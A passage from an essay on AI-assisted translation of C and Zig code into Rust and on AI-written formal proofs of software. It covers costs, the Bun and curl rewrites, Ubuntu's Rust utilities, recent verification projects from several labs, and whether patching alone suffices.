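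Funders have had a good reason to hesitate, which is the price. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses seL4, the small core of an operating system, as its reference. Proving its roughly 10,000 lines correct took 20 person-years. The limited evidence suggests that the effort grows with the square of a program's size, so a program of *n* lines would take about

20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years,

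divided by however much AI speeds up the work. By this formula, 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made people ten times faster.

In the Great Refactor budget, a verification expert costs about $308,000 a year, including benefits and taxes. At that rate, even with a tenfold speed-up, the proposal's entire budget would pay for verifying a single program of about 126,000 lines, while Bradley and Sastry hope to translate 100 million lines for the same money. A hundredfold speed-up would raise the size of that program only to about 400,000 lines, because the cost of verification grows with the square of a program's length. Small libraries are therefore better value. Verifying zlib, a compression library of 55,000 lines that Linux and many devices use, would cost about $19 million with a tenfold speed-up and under $2 million with a hundredfold one.

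These figures are very rough because, as the essay acknowledges, they start from one project and leave out the work of writing the specification. The essay's forecast that AI would bring speed-ups of three to ten times over the next few years also looks cautious now. AI agents have since written complete machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups in a matter of weeks. The essay's warning that results in competition mathematics might not carry over to messy real code still applies, but funders who turned down verification because it took too many person-years should redo their estimates.

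The essay proposes two options for funders. The riskier one is to improve AI until it can verify programs of more than a million lines. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and plan from the start how people will adopt the result. Neither option solves the free-rider problem, because even with cheaper proofs, an open-source project's maintainers do most of the work while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

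### Whether publicity moves money

If exploits attract money to flaw finding, new funding for it should have followed the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's credits aren't evidence of this, because the company announced them together with the exploits. If the credits helped to raise the number of vulnerabilities published that spring, as Epoch AI suspected, then the funding led to news about flaws, rather than the news attracting the funding.

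The Akrites project is better evidence. The Linux Foundation launched it in June, eleven weeks after Mythos Preview, with support from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lagonsin (2026), in *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws*, says it aims to speed up fixes for flaws that could affect banks, hospitals and power grids. The timing suggests that the new findings created demand for patching. But the Linux Foundation and all three companies were launch partners in Project Glasswing, so they knew from direct experience what the model could find and did not need to learn it from headlines.

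Exploits have also given advocates of prevention a new argument. On November 9, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord founded the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit that wants software makers to prevent whole classes of flaws through better design. The two previously led a similar campaign at CISA, where they helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

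*Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) says that AI's ability to find and exploit flaws is exposing decades of postponed decisions. It also says that "the defects AI is finding aren't new" and that most of the public had not known how long they had been there. This is the clearest sign that attack results can help the case for prevention. But Zabierek and Lord believed in prevention long before these models existed, and their nonprofit is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether the argument convinces donors.

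Other support for Rust has grown since April without any clear link to the exploits. OpenAI joined the Rust Foundation in June and NVIDIA, another Glasswing partner, joined in September, according to the foundation. OpenAI's announcement is about maintaining software that AI companies depend on, and its engineer Predrag Gruevski praised Rust for performance and reliability as well as security. Canonical's stated reason for its PhD project was the cost and risk of rewriting old C code by hand. OpenAI and Canonical may have had Mythos Preview in mind, but neither gave it as a reason.

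Some of the most important funding for translation came much earlier. DARPA started TRACTOR in 2024, the same year that Google funded the start of the work on Rust and C++, and Newmark's support for Prossimo goes back to 2023. After decades of ordinary flaws, DARPA could justify its program without a model that exploited them, by pointing out that memory errors were the most common type of disclosed vulnerability.

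If the new attention brings in money, patching will probably get it first, since a hospital can't leave a known flaw in its software for three years while the code is rewritten. A large number of bug reports could even delay translation, because the maintainers who triage them would also have to review and adopt a Rust version. Bradley and Sastry seem to have expected maintainers' time to be scarce, since they set aside $10 million for grants to open-source maintainers, twice as much as for AI.

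## What translation and proof have delivered

The complaint that labs show too few rewrites and proofs matters only if they work. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from human programmers, whose work took years. In 2026, AI translated an image library and Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript, into Rust, then proved that parts of more than a hundred open-source libraries can't crash under certain conditions. The results against memory errors are very good, but other kinds of mistakes have survived. The new code has reached users fastest where one organization controls the software.

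### Google's rewrite of giflib

giflib is a C library for GIF images, so it closely resembles the image library with the missing check. Google's security team used AI to help rewrite it in Rust and reduce the danger from memory errors, as Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* explains. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the team automated the migration, kept the library compatible and matched the old version's speed. Speed was a real concern, because Rust's bounds checks take time.

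Showing that the new library behaved like the old one was harder. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs, usually by altering earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. In differential fuzzing, the fuzzer gives each input to both versions and compares the results. If the C and Rust libraries decode an unusual GIF into different pictures, an engineer has the exact file to investigate. Differential fuzzing still tests only a sample of the possible files.

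The comparison is also easy to set up badly. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, describes rewriting in Rust a small part of Linux that had contained a known vulnerability. The flaw came from a mismatch between how much memory the code reserved and how much it filled. An oversized block of memory would have made testing simpler, but the flaw could never have appeared, so the engineers kept the original size calculation. They also labeled every place where the Rust version deliberately differed from the C, so that a reviewer could tell intended changes from mistakes.

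InfoQ reports that AI translation still needed human oversight in Google's project. A fuzzer can't decide which of two results is right.

### The port of Bun

Anthropic has showcased a large translation project of its own, the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and its developers wrote it in 535,496 lines of Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), discloses that he works at Anthropic and did much of the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic later scheduled a session on the rewrite at one of its own events.

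Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude then analyzed how long the program needed each piece of data, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote the new code. Two others, which saw only the change and not the reasoning behind it, had to look for errors, and another made the corrections. The reviewers caught one piece of code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

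Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port after 11 days, when it had passed every test on every platform. His team had not skipped or deleted any tests.

Passing the tests showed that the port did everything earlier programmers had thought to check. By July, eight weeks after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves the whole check out of the released program. As a result, the released program skipped a step that kept web pages up to date during development, although the step still ran in the developers' own test builds.

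Another regression shows the benefit of Rust's bounds checks. The port accidentally lowered a limit on stored file names, which made an old mistake from the Zig code reachable for the first time. The bounds checks made Bun crash. Without them, as in Bun's Zig versions for Linux and macOS, it could have overwritten memory.

Sumner says the port was meant to improve stability, and that he was tired of worrying about crashes. Many of the bugs he wanted to prevent were memory errors, so the port should also improve security. The explicit security work came after the merge, with 11 rounds of review by Claude Code Security and constant fuzzing of the code that reads files. The fuzzer had run that code 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. The new version also fixed 128 existing bugs and ran 2 to 5% faster. In one test of 2,000 builds, it used 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB.

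Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and programming, checked his copy and found the names of 563 Rust files in it.

*Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), which Anthropic published in November, describes another translation. The old program was in Python, which is already memory-safe, and the aim was to use less computing power as traffic grew. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but trusting it took longer because customers rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's engineers checked the new service against the old one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences. Labs evidently like to show translation when it makes software cheaper or more reliable, though security was a side benefit in one of these projects and played little part in the other.

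### What a rewrite costs

Sumner puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, compared with the industry estimate of $1,000 a line for rewriting by hand. His figure excludes his own time and everything after the merge. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year, which would also have cost much less than $1,000 a line.

Someone has since translated curl from C to Rust for even less. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes two recent Rust versions, one of which reportedly cost $8,600, or under 5 cents per line of C. Its agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

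These prices make the Great Refactor's budget look more realistic. Bradley and Sastry budgeted $5 million for AI services to translate 100 million lines, or 5 cents a line. At curl's price, that would be just about enough, but at Bun's price the AI bill would be $31 million. Both programs also had unusually thorough tests. Stenberg, who maintains curl, says the agents could succeed because his project had thousands of tests, excellent documentation and years of public code for models to learn from. A neglected library with no tests would probably cost more to translate and certainly more to check.

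He also considers the price irrelevant, because writing code once was never the difficult part. His team fixed about 200 bugs while the agents were translating, and the Rust copies lack those fixes. The copies' owners could translate each new change, about 11 a day, but they would then depend on the C project for as long as it kept improving.

### Mistakes that Rust does not prevent

The 26.10 release of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, uses the uutils project's Rust versions of all its basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Zellic audited this code in two rounds and found 113 issues, none of them memory errors. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, published 44 of the issues as vulnerabilities.

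Some of the errors were still serious. The delete command could bypass the safeguard that stops it from erasing the whole system, and a typing mistake in another command could shut down every program the user was running. The developers introduced these logic errors during the rewrite. The older C tools have had decades of corrections, so a rewrite can bring back mistakes that other people fixed long ago. Because of this risk, Canonical kept the C versions of three commands in its long-term release in April. Simple file commands may never have had many memory errors, so Ubuntu's clean result is probably weaker evidence about Rust than the same result from an image library would be.

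Stenberg's figures for curl are a stronger argument against rewriting code in a memory-safe language such as Rust. His team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and he thinks a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of them.

| Software | Year | Memory errors among its flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Android, before most of its Rust code | 2019 | About 76% |
| Android, with about 5 million lines of Rust | 2025 | Under 20% |
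| curl, in C | 2026 | 17% |
| Ubuntu's basic commands, in Rust | 2026 | None of 113 issues |

The familiar 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular program. People have reviewed and tested curl so heavily that the memory errors that are easiest to find may already be gone. Curl's percentage also counts all flaws equally, although a memory error that gives an attacker control of a computer matters more than several minor mistakes. One of Stenberg's readers pointed out that fourteen fewer vulnerabilities would still be worth having in a program used almost everywhere.

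Senior Linux developers have a similar disagreement about Rust. Botmonster Tech quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saying that Rust fixes "a few easy bugs" but not errors of logic. Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have eliminated 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Both could be right, since most of the about 13 vulnerabilities that developers fix in Linux every day are small mistakes in C.

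Android has the longest record, which is clearer evidence for writing new code in Rust than for translating old code. Google left most of the old C and C++ in place, but memory errors still fell because new code contains more undiscovered flaws than code that people have been correcting for years. Vander Stoep describes Rust later spreading to Android's Linux kernel and to firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A flaw in firmware gives an attacker a lot of power, and many other protections are too slow to use there.

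Android's experience suggests that translating an old library would be a poor use of a Rust programmer's time. AI makes translation more worthwhile, because the work now takes little effort and because old code is no longer as safe as its age suggests. AI finds old flaws that people had missed, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

AI may also help with mistakes that Rust doesn't prevent. Ordinary tools struggle to detect logic errors because the program doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find these errors, and the simplest worked best. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, names the two best methods. In one, the model reads the code for flaws. In the other, it tries to argue informally that the program is correct, and any step it can't justify points to a possible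 bug.

### How a specification, a program and a proof fit together

A formal proof is much stricter than such an argument. To prove that no picture can make the image library write outside its memory, engineers first have to state that rule in a language a computer can check, such as Lean. They also need the program, preferably in the compiled form that runs on the device, since the compiler could introduce mistakes. Finally, they need a mathematical model of the processor that defines what each instruction does to memory. The proof shows, step by step, that the program's instructions never break the rule, and a proof checker verifies each step.

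Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense they write and they have to try again.

The rule itself can still be the wrong one. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, claimed that he had Opus 5.5 restate a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the bugs were real but say this doesn't establish that the code is now correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their argument holds even though they work for Runtime Verification, which sells that expertise.

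Google DeepMind's approach limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents look for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker verifies it against the approved specification, so an agent can't make its job easier by weakening the specification. Nobody has to read the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof the agents wrote, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is 0.4% of the total, but about three times the length of seL4's C code.

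### Proofs of software that people use

The work on seL4 took 20 person-years and produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October and November 2026, three groups published proofs made with AI about compiled software.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
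| Published | October 22 | October 30 | November 10 |
| Software | Parts of 123 open-source libraries | One complete Linux program | One-to-one messaging code from Signal |
| What the proof covers | No crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks | The program's behavior from start to finish | Secrecy of messages and identity of the sender |
| Processor type | RISC-V | x86 | AArch64 |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) comes closest to what critics have asked for. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on libraries that Google already fuzzes continuously through OSS-Fuzz. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that pass it a test input. Claude proved for 239 entry points that no input under 64 MB causes a failure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for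 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible files of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established this.

The project also avoided much of the difficulty with specifications, because the rule is nearly the same for every library. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, in libraries that Google's fuzzers had been testing all along.

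The guarantee covers the library's entry points, not every way a program could use the library, and it assumes that the model of Linux and the processor is accurate. Because the proof is for RISC-V, it doesn't directly cover the code that most servers and desktop computers run, which is x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that x86 is considerably harder to model. Leip's group believes it has published the first proof of this kind for a complete x86 Linux program, which it produced using leading AI models and expert guidance.

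DeepMind's proof covers fewer programs but a more demanding property. Signal's encryption should protect earlier messages even if someone steals a phone's current keys, and should later make new messages secret again. Mathematicians had studied such guarantees for protocol designs. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect these guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library.

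The number of libraries verified is a better measure of this progress than the number of lines of proof. Machines probably write wordier proofs than people do, and the published line counts differ. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports 180 million lines for Anthropic's project, which would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits the same project with a billion lines. For Signal, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give "over three million", about half the figure in the technical paper. Estimates based on seL4 put the cost of verifying just one library, zlib, at almost $2 million even if AI made people a hundred times faster. Those estimates were for full correctness. They are clearly out of date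 for proving the absence of crashes, which is much easier.

These announcements added proof to the labs' security showcases, which had lacked it until the summer. Anthropic's came from the Frontier Red Team, and its 15 named contributors include Keane Lucas and Nicholas Carlini, who had both publicized Claude's skill at attacks. Its introduction gives such attacks as the reason the usual defenses are no longer enough.

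### Proof for the unsafe parts of Rust

Translation and proof can also support each other. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked "unsafe", roughly the same share as in Android. Most of these blocks are a single line that deals with a C or C++ component. Bun still relies on large components in those languages, including its JavaScript engine, and a memory error in them can still do damage. Careless translation can add to the danger by copying flaws along with the code. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,653 C programs and found that some kinds of vulnerability persisted in the Rust versions. The best of those models, GPT-4o, is now very old, but the danger remains.

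Reviewers can at least use the markings to find unsafe code in Rust, which they cannot do in Zig or C. Every Rust program also depends on the unsafe code inside Rust's standard library, the collection of basic functions that comes with the language. Proving that code correct once would benefit every Rust program.

The Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud company, AWS, started a contest in November 2024 to verify the Rust standard library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* explains that organizers split the job into challenges with prizes, which anyone could attempt with any approved tool. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 harnesses for a tool called Kani and more than 50 other proofs. Each harness sets up a function so that Kani can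 check it for all possible inputs. By October 2025, progress had leveled off with only a small part of the library covered.

AWS then built Autoharness, which writes a harness for every library function it can handle. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified 11,970 of them as free of certain errors, such as reading outside a block of memory. That is more than 16 times the number of harnesses people had written by hand. Autoharness uses conventional automation, not a language model. A function that passes can still return the wrong answer, and the Foundation acknowledges that some of the 11,970 results are more meaningful than others.

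Rust's guarantee can also fail in the compiler. In the logic-bug study, according to Faisal, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust really is safe, and Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program without any unsafe code that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler flaw that allows this had existed for more than seven years. It reflects badly on Rust but hardly reduces its safety advantage over C, because programmers are unlikely to write such a program by accident, and a single fix to the compiler will protect everyone who uses the new version.

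### Maintainers and adoption

Translated libraries need maintainers, and a daily.dev summary of an IEEE Spectrum article about the Great Refactor lists the small number of Rust experts among the main obstacles. According to the same summary, AI could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines. Bun's translation has since exceeded that length a hundredfold, but the number of maintainers can't grow that fast.

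Several teams have had less trouble with Rust skills than they feared. Sumner kept the Rust version of Bun close to the Zig original so that anyone who understood the old code could follow the new. Meta's *From C to Rust on Mobile* (2026) features two engineers rewriting one of the company's main messaging libraries, neither of whom started as a Rust expert. Kling says in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026) that many contributors to his browser project already knew the language. All these teams wanted to switch, but a volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may reasonably decline a machine-written replacement from a stranger.

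Proof has further to go. *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) argues that even perfect proof-writing AI would achieve little unless working programmers knew that proof was possible and felt comfortable asking for it. Anthropic's project suggests a partial way around this, since it proved properties of existing compiled code without requiring the maintainers to learn Lean. But someone would need to redo or update the proofs when the code changed, and curl alone changes about 11 times a day.

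Adoption has been quick when the people who wrote the new version also controlled the product. Claude Code was running on the Rust version of Bun about five weeks after the merge, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Canonical replaced Ubuntu's commands over about a year. Users of Stenberg's curl have no particular reason to switch to the Rust copies, though these may be good programs.

### Whether patching is enough

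Galois, the formal methods company, thinks defenders can't win by finding and fixing flaws. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* cites Mozilla's 423 security fixes in one month as a warning. Defenders need to find every bug, while an attacker needs only one good one, and AI reduces the resources every attack takes. In the company's view, the only solution is to prove that whole classes of attack are impossible.

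*CRISP & CLEAR* describes a project by Galois, which sells this kind of work, to translate C into Rust and verify that the two versions behave alike. Even Galois advises against verifying whole systems, so any code its customers leave unverified will still need patches.

Google's experience with Chrome shows how much patching can do in the meantime. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that look for flaws in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine. In six months, the AI system Big Sleep found 45 flaws and a conventional fuzzer found 37. Google can fix such flaws and update Chrome without waiting for anyone to rewrite V8 or prove it correct. But the result also supports Galois, because each tool missed many flaws that the other could find. Only a quarter of the reported flaws overlapped, though further experiments put the true overlap at about 60%. There is no reason to think that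 the two tools together found everything.

The main argument for patching first is that it is faster. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends combining proof with other measures that work on larger programs and bring results sooner. But patching's speed advantage is shrinking. AI translated Bun in less than the 90 days maintainers usually get to fix one flaw, and maintainers have missed that deadline for most of the flaws Anthropic reported in May.

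A steady supply of patches may be good enough for software that updates every few weeks, such as a browser. But a hospital scanner may get only one update in several years. If that update fixes a single flaw in its C image library, the scanner remains exposed to every memory error found in the library afterwards, whereas replacing the library with a Rust version prevents most of those errors.
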